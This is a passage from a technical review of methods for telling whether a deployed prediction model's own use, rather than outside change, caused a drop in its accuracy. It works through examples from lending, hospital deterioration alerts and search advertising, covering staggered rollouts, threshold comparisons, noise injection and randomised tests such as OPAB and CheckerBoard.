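| Branches that switched to the new model | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Branches still on the old model | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The branches on the old model rose by two points without the new model. If the other branches would also have risen by two points without it, r_1(old) there is 12%, so two of their six points are exogenous and four are self-caused. In terms of loss, 0.016 of the 0.048 rise is exogenous. The two groups need not start at the same level. If the old-model branches had gone from 8% to 10%, the estimate would have been the same.

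*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) sets out three assumptions that apply here. Parallel trends means that without the new model both groups would have had the same expected change. A lender that launched first in towns where a large employer was closing would break this assumption and blame its model for the effects of the job losses. An operator can check whether the trends were parallel in the years before the launch, but that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed parallel. No anticipation means that the new model had no effect before it arrived. If branch managers relaxed their lending standards in the months before the switch, last year's 10% would already be too high. Irreversibility means that a branch keeps the new model once it has it.

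The calculation also assumes that the new model has no effect on branches that do not use it. This can be false if applicants it refuses go to those branches instead. Suppose that the outside world did not change, and that each group of branches used to make 1,000 loans a year in this band, with 100 defaults. The new model refuses 100 applicants whom the old one would have accepted, and their average risk of default is 32%. They apply at the other branches, where the old model grants the loans. Those branches now have 132 defaults on 1,100 loans, so their default rate has risen from 10% to 12%.

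The table would look the same as before, and the lender would still conclude that two points were exogenous. In fact r_1(old) is 10% and all six points are self-caused. The new model also caused the two-point rise in the branches that never used it.

Movement in the other direction would exaggerate the model's effect. Suppose the exogenous rise is two points, but 250 borrowers with a 4% default risk move to the other branches to escape the new prices. The default rate at those branches becomes 130 defaults on 1,250 loans, or 10.4%. The lender would then attribute 5.6 points to its model instead of four.

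If the lender records where each person first applied, it can count them under that branch, which in the first example returns the old-model branches' rate to 10%. It can also use distant branches for comparison. More formally, *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) gives each unit an exposure level, which for a branch might be the number of neighbouring branches with the new model. It then uses units that never adopt, at the relevant exposure level, to separate the effect of switching from the spillover. This needs enough such units at each level, and a lender that plans to convert every branch will not have them.

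Hospitals face a similar risk when staff move between units. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a protocol for a staggered rollout across six units of one hospital, notes that nurses spend most of the day in one unit while physicians visit many. A physician who has learned from the alerts in one unit may watch for the same signs in a unit that does not have the alerts yet.

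### Cases just above and below a threshold

Many models lead to action only when a score passes a cutoff. Cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, but only one side receives the action, so a regression discontinuity design uses the jump in outcomes at the cutoff to estimate the action's effect. The key assumption, according to Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026) in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, is that patients on either side are comparable. Their example is a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected lung clots. Patients above the cutoff for a scan averaged about 60 years old and those below it about 50, but the age gap was much smaller close to the cutoff.

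*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a prediction model at Stanford Hospital. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, it alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were supposed to discuss the patient using a checklist. The main analysis covered 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65. The share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cutoff than just below it (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

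The researchers then repeated the comparison on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff. They found no significant jump, which supports the view that the alert caused the difference. The result is still fragile because the interval included zero when they used patients more than nine points from the cutoff.

The events counted are mostly those the model was built to predict, so an effective alert makes some predictions turn out wrong by preventing the events. The threshold comparison estimates how many events near the cutoff are missing from an accuracy check for this reason.

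Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend several checks. Neither patients' characteristics before treatment nor the number of patients should jump at the cutoff. An artificial cutoff where nothing changes should show no effect. Passing these checks cannot prove the design is valid. The design fails if another policy starts at the same score, or if people can push their score to the side they prefer, as loan applicants might if they learned the cutoff. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, so the alert could have a very different effect on a patient who scores 90. In lending, the method works for a cutoff between two interest rates but not for one between approval and refusal, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

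When patients are scored repeatedly, the care that results from an alert can change their later scores. Gallo and colleagues studied an alert triggered by scores above 65 and used each patient's highest score, which can come from after the alert. They acknowledged this risk but found little delay between the first score above 65 and the highest one. They expected any lowering of later scores to make the alert look less effective than it was.

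In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) shows that the bias can be worse. In the simplest model, each patient has two scores, evenly spread between −1 and 1, with the cutoff at zero. A higher second score means a higher risk, and treatment cuts everyone's risk by four percentage points. An alert after the first score lowers the second score by 1 in half of the patients and raises it by 1 in the rest.

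Patients just below the cutoff have a 35% risk. Patients just above it would have a 40% risk without treatment, because if the alert lowers the second score, patients who would have scored high the second time stay near the cutoff. Treatment reduces their risk to 36%, which prevents four events per 100 patients, but comparing 36% with 35% makes treatment appear to cause one.

In this example, the number of patients doesn't jump at the cutoff, so the usual check would miss the bias. Narrowing the window or adjusting for other patient characteristics doesn't remove it. Under Hait's assumptions, an exactly smooth patient count at the cutoff does rule out bias if alerts can only move later scores in one direction. Using the first score instead of the highest gives the right answer when early and late treatment have the same effect. Hait studied the design but did not reassess the Stanford result.

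### Putting the old model back for a time

An operator with no comparison group can restore the old model, θ0, for a few weeks and see whether outcomes return to their earlier level. This estimates D_t2(θ0), the data under the old model at a later date t2. It equals D_t1(θ0) only if nothing outside the model changed between t1 and t2 and the new model's effects ended when the operator withdrew it.

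The second condition is often doubtful. Lee and Zrnic describe a line of research on stateful models, where earlier deployments continue to influence the data. Borrowers who struggled with high prices may still have the resulting debts a month after the prices fall. Suppose a new model added four points to the rate of missed payments, and half of that effect persists through the month of the reversal. The rate then falls by only two points, and the operator wrongly attributes the other two to outside change.

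A longer reversal lets more of the model's effect fade but gives the world more time to change. Switching back and forth several times helps separate the model's effect from outside changes, because a recession is unlikely to begin and end when the switches happen. The method works much better for outcomes that appear quickly, such as hospital readmissions within 30 days, than for slower ones such as loan defaults. It also exposes people to a model that the organisation has already decided to replace, so a random holdout is usually the better choice if the operator can plan ahead.

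### When stored records are enough

Sometimes the operator has only the records from the period when the new model was in use everywhere. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when such records reveal the effect of a prediction on its outcome. Let ŷ be the prediction that a person received. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

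M is the average outcome for people with features x if the organisation gave them the prediction ŷ, whatever its model would normally have predicted. The "do" means that the organisation sets the prediction deliberately, so it is not just one that people with those features happened to get. An operator who can estimate M from this year's records can estimate r_1(old) by putting the old model's predictions into M in place of the new ones.

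Most models always give the same prediction for the same features, which makes it hard to separate the prediction's effect from that of the features. Suppose x is a borrower's debt level on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts a risk of ŷ = x/2, and the true default rate is 0.1x + 0.4ŷ. The records then fit two explanations equally well: a default rate of 0.3x, with no effect from the prediction, or 0.6ŷ, with no direct effect from debt. If the lender switched to a model that predicts x/4, the true rate would be 0.2x, but the two explanations would give 0.3x and 0.15x. More records from the original model would not help choose between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that M is not identifiable from the records of a model like this without further assumptions.

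They found three conditions under which the records are enough.

**Randomness in predictions.** If people with the same features sometimes received different predictions, the operator can compare those people directly. This works only if the new model could have given each kind of person the prediction that the old model would have given. Some organisations already add noise to predictions to protect privacy, and the next section covers adding it to make this comparison possible.

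**An overparameterised deployed model.** Here the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the direct effect of debt on default risk is a straight line, but the model's predictions curve upwards with debt. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the predictions, and its size shows how strong their effect is. This assumes that the direct relation really is simple. If the direct effect of debt also curves upwards, the operator will mistake that curve for an effect of the model. The method also assumes that the direct effect of the features and the effect of the prediction add together.

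If the model only gives labels such as "high risk" and "low risk", the prediction jumps at a boundary while the features change smoothly. A jump in outcomes at that boundary shows the effect of the label, as in a threshold comparison. This result extends to everyone only if the effects of the label and the features add together, so that the label affects all people equally. Otherwise it applies only near the boundary.

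Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census income data, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They fitted a second model that used the deployed model's predictions as an extra input. When the deployed model was simple and deterministic and there was no noise, the extra input made forecasts under a new model worse. When they added even a small amount of noise, made the deployed model more complex, or rounded its predictions, the second model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new model. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the deployed model's. They therefore recommend using the method for small, gradual changes.

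The method works only if the organisation logs the prediction each person received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call for this to become standard practice, since common research datasets rarely include predictions. Recalculating them later is risky if the organisation has since changed the model or its input feeds.

The theory also leaves out some of the ways models cause drift. It assumes that predictions do not change people's features, so it does not cover applicants who rearrange their finances to suit the model. It also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome, so it does not cover the crowded clinic. Finally, it treats M as fixed, so records that span the start of a recession would mix two different relations. Using records from a single period reduces this mixing.

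Records of successive refits can also help estimate the model's effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a simple case where each refitted model's prediction equals s + β × the previous prediction. Here s is the part of the outcome that no model affects, and β is the strength of the feedback. If three successive models predict 10%, 14% and 16% for the same kind of borrower, the second change is half the size of the first, so β is 0.5 and s is 14% − 0.5 × 10% = 9%.

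This works only while the environment stays the same. If a recession raises s from 9% to 10% before the last refit, the third prediction is 17%. The changes are then four points and three points, and the same calculation gives a β of 0.75. Hardt notes that without further assumptions the ratio no longer isolates the feedback once the environment drifts, so the method cannot show whether a recession or the model was responsible.

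### Using recorded actions

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) define two effects in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. The deployment effect is the average outcome with a model in use minus the average outcome with no model. The retraining effect is the average outcome with an updated model minus the average with the previous one. Both measure changes in the outcome itself, such as the share of patients readmitted, not in the accuracy of the predictions. The retraining effect corresponds to the self-caused part of the change when θ1 is a refitted version of θ0.

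In one simulated example, about half of people have a bad outcome when no model is in use. A model trained on those data prompts action for everyone with a predicted risk above one half, and the action prevents the bad outcome. The rate of bad outcomes falls to about one in 33, a deployment effect of about −0.47. When developers refit the model on the new data, it stops flagging the people the action had protected, and the bad outcomes return. The retraining effect is about +0.47, which cancels the gain.

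Boeken and colleagues prove that records of features and outcomes from one deployment cannot identify either effect without further assumptions. Identification can become possible with a "domain pivot", a set of recorded facts that accounts for all of the model's influence on the outcome. If a hospital's model affects patients only by changing who gets a follow-up appointment, the appointment can serve as the pivot. The records must also include any other facts that influence both the appointment and the outcome.

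Suppose that, among patients with similar features, 20% of those with an appointment return to hospital, compared with 40% of those without one. Under the new model 80% get appointments, so 24% return. If only 30% would have got one under the old model, 34% would have returned, so the retraining effect is −10 percentage points. To estimate this effect, the hospital needs to know what doctors would have done under the old model. It can then calculate how many patients would have returned. Boeken and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's intended treatment before revealing the current prediction. The hospital could also show the old model's score to a second doctor and record what that doctor would do.

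The method assumes that intentions match real decisions, that the records contain both treated and untreated patients of each kind, and that only the deployment differs between the two situations. If a new drug made appointments more effective between the two periods, the 20% figure from one would be wrong for the other. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised comparison would measure the effects directly, and offer their approach for settings where randomising would be impractical or unethical.

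### Which accuracy to monitor when treatment prevents the event

These methods explain a fall in accuracy after it has happened. A hospital can also choose its accuracy measure so that successful treatment does not set off the alarm. Feng and colleagues propose this for the readmission model. For each patient, the model predicts the risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment. The hospital then monitors whether each prediction would be right if the patient received the corresponding treatment.

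Appointments that prevent readmissions lower the ordinary positive predictive value. Doctors' use of the scores can also raise the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not return, because untreated patients tend to be at lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare three monitoring criteria, each with two sources of data. In one, the hospital randomly assigns patients to an appointment or no appointment, and in the other, doctors choose who gets one.

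| What the procedure checks | Randomised treatment | Doctors choose treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a set level | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, and the records explain doctors' choices; needs a preliminary study of those choices |
| Predictive values stay above a set level in chosen subgroups | Same as above | Same as above |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | No further assumption | The records explain doctors' choices; no preliminary study |

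The procedures based on predictive values correct for treatment by weighting patients. A patient who went without an appointment, and had a one-in-five chance of doing so, counts five times to stand in for similar patients who were treated. The more closely doctors follow an accurate model, the closer some of these chances come to zero and the less reliable the weights become. The check for extreme risks uses no weights and compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

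Feng and colleagues simulated 12 situations in which patients' risk suddenly rose after the 500th patient. The rise was either 10% or 20%, affected outcomes either with or without an appointment, and applied to all patients, a subgroup the hospital had chosen to monitor, or one it had not. They also ran a naive procedure that used the ordinary predictive values.

The naive procedure was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose across the whole population, partly because its positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other situations it was among the slowest. Among the procedures that corrected for treatment, the check for extreme risks consistently detected the change best, especially when the change was small or affected few patients.

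Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one. Doctors already left most patients without an appointment, so ordinary records contained more of these cases than randomised data. The check on extreme risks performed similarly with either kind of data. Feng and colleagues conclude that this check, with doctors choosing the treatment, is a reasonable option for the readmission model.

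Before using the recommended check, the developers may have to recalibrate the model, because the check also flags errors that were there from the start, even in a small subgroup. Its result is harder to interpret than a predictive value. The simulations also relied on the assumption that the records explained doctors' choices. If doctors respond to signs of frailty that nobody writes down, a difference between the patients can look like an effect of the model.

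An operator can learn more from the ordinary and corrected measures together than from either alone. If the positive predictive value falls while the risks predicted for each treatment remain accurate, more flagged patients are probably receiving appointments that work. If the predicted risks become inaccurate too, something else has changed. There could be a new illness, or the model could be having an effect by another route, such as filling the clinic so that each appointment does less good.

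## Randomising predictions to detect feedback

Holdout groups and staggered rollouts compare people who came under different models. An operator can also vary one model's predictions at random and check whether later data change with them. As the previous section explained, stored records often cannot replace such a test. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves that market records cannot replace it if they come from a time when nobody acted on the forecasts, and shows that ordinary regression can estimate the feedback once the actions vary at random.

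### Adding noise to each prediction

The mildest way to create this variation is to add a small random number to every prediction before anyone uses it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed this in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014) because a search company's advertising team feared that other teams would distort one of its classifiers by using it. Their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers calls the property it detects "shoppiness". In their example, human raters label about 100,000 pairs of search queries and advertisements once, and the developers fit a classifier that uses click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. Another team then adds seller ratings to the high-scoring advertisements. More people click on them, so the classifier scores them even higher. The raters supply no further labels, so nobody can measure the classifier's errors, which a detector such as DDM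 needs.

The noise method needs no labels after the first fit. It has four steps:

1. For each case, compute the prediction ŷ_now and draw a random number ν with an average of zero. Store both.
2. Publish ŷ_now + ν in place of ŷ_now.
3. In the next period, compute the new prediction, ŷ_next, from the new features.
4. Regress ŷ_next on ν across all the cases.

If the feedback is linear, then

ŷ_next = u + β · (ŷ_now + ν)

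where β is the strength of the feedback and u is the prediction the model would have made if nobody had ever seen its earlier ones. Like r_1(old), u is unobservable. The operator doesn't need it, because ν comes from a random number generator and has no relation to u or to ŷ_now. The only route from ν to the next prediction runs through people or systems that used the published score, so the slope of the regression estimates β.

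The method works only if nobody outside the modelling team has the original score. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), a later account of the method, describes adding the noise "secretly" and giving other teams only the altered predictions. If a team could still read the original score, the method would not detect feedback from that team's use of it.

### Why outside events cannot produce a slope

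Suppose a lender adds 0.1 to the published scores of a random half of its borrowers and subtracts 0.1 from the rest. A recession then raises every borrower's next score by 0.3. Without feedback, both halves rise by 0.3 and the gap between them is zero. The gap is still about zero if the recession hits risky borrowers harder, because a random split puts about the same number of them in each half. With a feedback slope of 0.2, the half with the higher published scores ends up 0.04 higher on average (0.2 times the 0.2 gap in published scores), with or without a recession. Chance can still leave the halves slightly unequal, and the standard error measures how much.

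However, an outside event could change the strength of the feedback. If higher prices do more harm in a recession, the slope will be steeper that year, so the estimate applies only to the period of the test.

The method also misses feedback that moves every case's next prediction by the same amount, because cases with high and low noise then move together, as they do in a recession. Wager and colleagues note that the regression cannot recover this common part, and they set the average feedback to zero by convention. If a lender's prices weakened a whole town's economy and so every borrower's finances, this common effect would look like exogenous drift.

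### How many cases the noise method needs

The standard error of the slope is approximately

s / (σ · √n)

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the next predictions around whatever the regression already explains, σ is the spread of the added noise, and n is the number of cases. Wager and colleagues measured predictions in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Noise of 0.1 on this scale is small. It typically moves a 10% prediction to somewhere between 9.1% and 10.9%.

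Suppose the next predictions have a standard deviation of 2, mostly because the cases differ. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 50,000 cases, the standard error of the slope is 2 / (0.1 × 224), or about 0.09, so a true slope of 0.05 would be too small to detect reliably.

But most of the spread is predictable, because a case with a high score now will probably have a high score next time. The operator can fit a smooth curve that predicts ŷ_next from ŷ_now, subtract the curve's prediction from ŷ_next, and regress only the remainder on the noise. Wager and colleagues prove that this removes from s² exactly the variation that the current prediction explains. If a spread of 0.5 remains, the standard error falls to about 0.022, and a slope of 0.05 is more than two standard errors from zero. Without the adjustment, the same precision would take 16 times as many cases, or 800,000.

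Doubling the noise also halves the standard error, but it makes the published predictions worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* simulates this trade-off with 100,000 predictions a week for a year. Each prediction raised the next value of the model's only feature by 0.3 times the prediction. Every week the simulated operator estimated this effect and subtracted it before publishing again. With noise of 0.1, the corrections at first helped little, but the error soon fell. Noise of 0.7 seemed about right, while noise of 1.3 made the early predictions poor without making later ones much more stable.

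### The search-engine pilot

Feedback can be nonlinear. For example, it may jump at a threshold if another team acts only on scores above it. Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a curve, f, to the feedback. For each case, they take the next prediction and subtract the average next prediction among cases with the same current prediction. They attribute the difference to f(ŷ_now + ν) minus the average of f over the noise that the case might have received. They allow f to bend smoothly and to jump at one point chosen in advance.

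The researchers tried this on a classifier that a search engine was using. They took about 100,000 historical cases from its logs, used half to fit the classifier and half for the test, and simulated five periods with noise of 0.1. They also simulated the feedback, using about half a dozen rules. Each rule raised a feature by a random amount in the next period if the feature was already high and the published prediction was above 50%. This was a fairly hard test because the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, but the fit was imperfect.

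The pilot is therefore evidence that the method can find a loop of a known form in realistic data, but not that the search engine had a loop. A NeurIPS reviewer also objected that the paper gave the size of the added noise but not the natural spread of the predictions, so readers could not judge whether 0.1 was a small disturbance. The authors replied that the company would not allow more detail, since spammers could exploit it. The missing figure matters because, in the earlier calculation with 50,000 cases, the standard error could be 0.022 or 0.09 depending on its value.

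The appendix to the preprint *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) describes six artificial examples in more detail. Each had 100,000 pairs of old and new predictions, a natural spread of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. The method recovered the feedback curve in all six, including one with no feedback. The estimates were less accurate for predictions near 100% because few cases had such high scores.

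Another reviewer noted that the method assumes a prediction directly affects only the next period. If a high loan price takes a year to damage a borrower's finances, next month's scores won't reflect the damage. The operator can look for slow effects by storing the noise and regressing much later predictions on it, as long as each period's noise is drawn independently.

### Testing for an effect on outcomes

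A model's predictions can affect its later scores, the outcomes it predicts, or both. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that a sequence of predictions is not enough to establish an effect on outcomes. For example, the price a lender charges for a loan could cause a default without changing any feature the model uses. The model would then lose accuracy while its next scores stayed the same.

The operator can find such effects by regressing the outcome itself on the noise. Suppose a lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 log-odds to the risk scores that set the prices of 50,000 loans, about 10% of which default. A yes-or-no outcome with a 10% rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3 / (0.1 × √50,000), or about 1.3 percentage points of default per unit of log-odds.

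*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a blunter test, outcome performativity A/B detection (OPAB), for use before any model is deployed, while an organisation is still collecting its training data. The organisation assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, acts on it and records the outcome. A chi-squared test then checks whether the outcome rates of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. As with the noise method, a recession affects both groups alike.

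Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome rate is a among cases given a 0 and b among cases given a 1, the number is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The constant 3.841 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. N is about 240 for rates of 10% and 16%, and about 7,200 for rates of 10% and 11%. These figures are too low for planning. At those sizes the expected test result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the organisation needs roughly twice as many cases, about 490 and 14,750 per group.

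If an organisation cannot test as many cases as the formula requires, the effect falls in what the paper calls a region of indistinguishability, where the test cannot reliably tell it from no effect. The researchers found such regions when they added simulated feedback to six public datasets and ran the test on a tenth of each.

They also tried OPAB on real randomised data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommendations at random positions on the page. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was negligible in size, and OPAB detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. Clicks were also very rare, which made detection harder. After they balanced the data by discarding most cases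 without a click, OPAB detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000, up from 5%. A position on a page is only a stand-in for a prediction, and Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset built to study predictions that change their own outcomes.

OPAB compares only the overall rates. If a prediction raises the risk for some people and lowers it by the same amount for others, the effects cancel and the test shows no effect. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out an effect, though a positive one is good evidence of it. An operator who suspects opposite effects can test groups separately, but each group then needs its own full sample.

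### CheckerBoard detection

Predictions can also change which cases arrive. If a fraud model keeps passing one kind of payment, criminals may send more of them. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard detection for changes of this kind. It works in three stages:

1. The operator divides the range of one feature into bands and imposes a prediction on each. With two bands, every case in the lower one might get a prediction of 1 and every case in the upper one a 0, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, the labels swap.
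2. For each trial and each class, the operator compares the first cases with the last. One figure records how the density of correctly predicted cases changed, and another records the same for wrongly predicted cases.
3. After many trials, a Mann-Whitney U test compares the two sets of figures. This test ranks all the values together and measures whether one set tends to rank higher. A significant difference counts as self-caused drift.

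The swapping is meant to cancel exogenous drift. Suppose an outside trend brings more cases of class 1 into the upper band. The extra cases are predicted correctly in trials that label this band 1 and wrongly in trials that label it 0, so over many trials the trend adds about equally to correct and wrong predictions. A self-fulfilling loop instead keeps increasing the number of correct predictions, whichever label the board assigns to the band.

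Since no dataset with known self-caused drift existed, the researchers built a generator. It draws cases from small clusters along a feature that runs from −1 to 1, and each cluster has a weight that sets how often cases come from it. Whenever the prediction for a case matches a target, the weight of its cluster rises by a fixed amount (a self-fulfilling loop) or falls by it (a self-defeating one). This amount is the strength of the feedback. The standard experiment used 100,000 cases in trials of 1,000, compared the first and last 100 cases of each trial, and ran 50 times for each setting with a significance threshold of 1%. The detection rates in two of the variants were:

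| Strength of feedback | Self-defeating loop | Self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method almost always detected strong loops, but it flagged the weakest ones no more often than it raised false alarms. Longer trials improved detection because loops had more time to develop. The researchers do not know which loop strengths occur in real systems, so these rates do not show how well the method would work for a particular lender.

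Across the experiments, false alarms occurred in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback. The upper end is far above the 1% that the threshold suggests, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the rate low. One possible reason for the excess is that the Mann-Whitney test assumes independent figures, but when the share of correct predictions rises, the share of wrong ones usually falls. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of feedback. If one system in ten had a feedback loop, and the method caught every loop but also gave false alarms for 10% of the other systems, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

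### CheckerBoard under exogenous drift

The researchers then added outside change to the simulations. In some experiments, sudden events moved every cluster to a random new place. These events caused few false alarms, and they greatly reduced detection of real loops only when they came more often than once per trial. In others, the clusters drifted slowly along the feature, and the detection rate hardly changed.

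Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that this second result is too optimistic, because it is easy to construct a case where slow drift defeats the method. If a group of cases moves from one band into the next before a trial ends, the density changes for a reason unrelated to the predictions, which can trigger a false alarm or hide a real loop. An outside cycle that matched the timing of the swaps would also be a problem. If trials lasted a week, for instance, customers paid every two weeks might apply more often whenever the same labels were in force. Choosing the labels for each trial at random would remove this risk.

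Gower-Winter and colleagues also ran ADWIN and DDM on the simulated loops. Both detectors need a model to monitor, so they tested each with a model that guessed at random and with a threshold model that predicted 1 whenever the feature was above zero. With random guesses, neither detector reliably found the drift, because the guesses do not shift the data in a consistent direction. With the threshold model, ADWIN found all but the weakest loops and did better than CheckerBoard. DDM failed in every setting because it responds only to rising errors, and these self-fulfilling loops often made the model more accurate.

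ADWIN's advantage holds only if the operator already knows that nothing outside the model is changing, and the same is true of newer detectors that only observe. The detector in Oda (2026), *What Changed?*, correctly identified whether P(X) or P(Y | X) had changed in all 40 of its simulated test runs, but either change can come from the model or from outside, as Check 4 showed.

In the last experiment, the researchers added simulated feedback to three public datasets. CheckerBoard detected nearly all but the weakest loops in data on water quality and loan approvals. It detected none at any strength in a set of 284,807 card payments, because only 0.172% were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 payments contains a fraud, so the density of fraud is zero at both the start and the end of most trials. Much larger windows would help, but they would need longer trials,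 which leave more time for outside changes.

### When effects spread between people

All these tests assume that a person's prediction affects only that person. Suppose a clinic has 100 follow-up appointments for 200 similar patients, and that 40% of patients return to hospital without an appointment and 20% return with one. The operator gives a random half of the patients a high score, and they take all the appointments. The readmission rate is then 20 points lower among patients with high scores, but the scores have only changed which patients return. Without the scores, the clinic would have divided the same 100 appointments differently among the 200 patients, and 60 people would have returned either way.

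To measure the total effect, the operator has to randomise whole groups with little contact between them, such as clinics or towns, so that any crowding happens inside a group. This takes many more people, because members of a group tend to have similar outcomes. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 20 branches of 500 loans and a correlation of only 0.02, the 10,000 loans carry about as much information as 910 independent ones. The noise method has a related problem in a market. Random numbers that average zero leave total demand almost unchanged, so any effect that works through the overall price becomes part of the common part, which the regression cannot recover.

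A small trial can also understate what happens when everyone uses the model. In one of Schmitt's examples, forecasts prompt trades that move prices against the forecast, and the extra squared error from this feedback grows with the square of adoption. At the feedback strength Schmitt chose for illustration, this extra error for an accurate forecaster is 0.005 at 5% adoption and 1.82 at full adoption. A much more cautious forecaster looks worse on historical data but becomes the better choice once adoption passes about 44%, which a trial on 5% of customers would not reveal.

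### The cost of wrong predictions

The methods differ greatly in how much they interfere with people. Noise of 0.1 changes a decision only for cases that were already close to a cut-off. OPAB ignores everything known about a person, and CheckerBoard ignores all but one feature, so many of their predictions will be wrong. CheckerBoard also needs a large share of the cases if the model itself is causing drift. In simulations, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the threshold model handled 25% of cases, and to 4% when it handled half. Narrower bands raised these rates to 100% and 12%.

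In some fields, randomising predictions is unacceptable. Gower-Winter and Krempl give the example of palliative care, which aims to comfort dying patients rather than cure them. A patient randomly assigned to it might have survived with treatment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list concern for users' welfare and the commercial value of accurate predictions as reasons an organisation may refuse to randomise. They add that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. The secrecy of the noise method is also harder to defend when it hides an experiment from patients than when it hides a score from colleagues.

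An organisation can limit the harm by capping the size of the noise, and the test may still give enough evidence to judge a modest update. It can also randomise the decision instead of the prediction, if the prediction affects people only through that decision. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that deploying any model in a field may be inappropriate if a useful test would be too costly or unethical and no other method could detect the effect.

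### Loops that have settled and loops that are too small

A test for drift will miss a feedback loop that has already finished changing the data. In the CheckerBoard simulations, the threshold model eventually produced data in which nearly all the cases above zero belonged to class 1 and nearly all those below it to class 0. The mix of cases then stopped changing, so there was no more drift to detect. The researchers suggest using the checkerboard to make every prediction at first, then gradually handing cases over to the model.

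The noise method can still work after a loop has settled, because the added noise disturbs the predictions again. If the slope is 0.5, noise of 0.1 still moves the next prediction by 0.05. This is useful because a settled loop can amplify an outside shock. In Hardt's formula from the previous section, where each prediction equals s plus β times the one before, the predictions settle at s / (1 − β). With β at 0.5, a recession that raises s by one point eventually raises the predictions by two points, one directly and one through the loop.

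Finding a feedback loop does not establish that it caused the fall in accuracy. In their pilot, Wager and colleagues judged that their simulated feedback might not be a serious concern yet, because on average it was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. According to the preprint, ignoring a linear feedback loop adds an expected squared error of β² times the average squared prediction. If β is 0.1 and the average squared prediction is 4, in log-odds, the loop adds 0.04. If the squared error on that scale has risen by 0.25, the loop accounts for about a sixth of the rise.

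The lender with 50,000 loans can make a similar calculation for defaults. Suppose its noise test shows that each extra unit of log-odds in the published score raises the default rate by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the effect is clearly different from zero. If the new model's scores are 0.2 units higher than the old model's would have been, the change of model accounts for about 0.8 points of a six-point rise in defaults, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. That puts r_1(old) at about 15.2%, so most of the rise is exogenous. The calculation assumes that the effect of small random changes in the score also holds for the larger difference between the two models, and that the new prices had no effect common to all borrowers.

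## Feedback in credit scoring

A score can change a lender's data in several ways. It can set the price of a loan, give applicants a reason to behave differently, make staff less careful about anything it leaves out, and lead to refusals that leave no repayment record. The evidence for these effects ranges from a randomised trial on real loans to a purely mathematical model.

### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

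*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a trial with a company in South Africa that made small, unsecured loans, typically at about 200% a year. In 2003 the company mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. A computer chose each client's interest rates at random, never above the client's normal rate. The letter showed an offer rate. Clients who applied and were approved then learned their contract rate, the rate they would actually pay, which in 41% of cases was lower than the offer rate. About half of the approved clients also learned that they could keep the contract rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

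This design separates two effects of a loan's interest rate. Borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different contract rates had agreed to the same deal, so any difference in repayment must come from the rate itself. Comparing borrowers who paid the same contract rate after accepting different offers shows whether a high advertised rate attracts riskier people.

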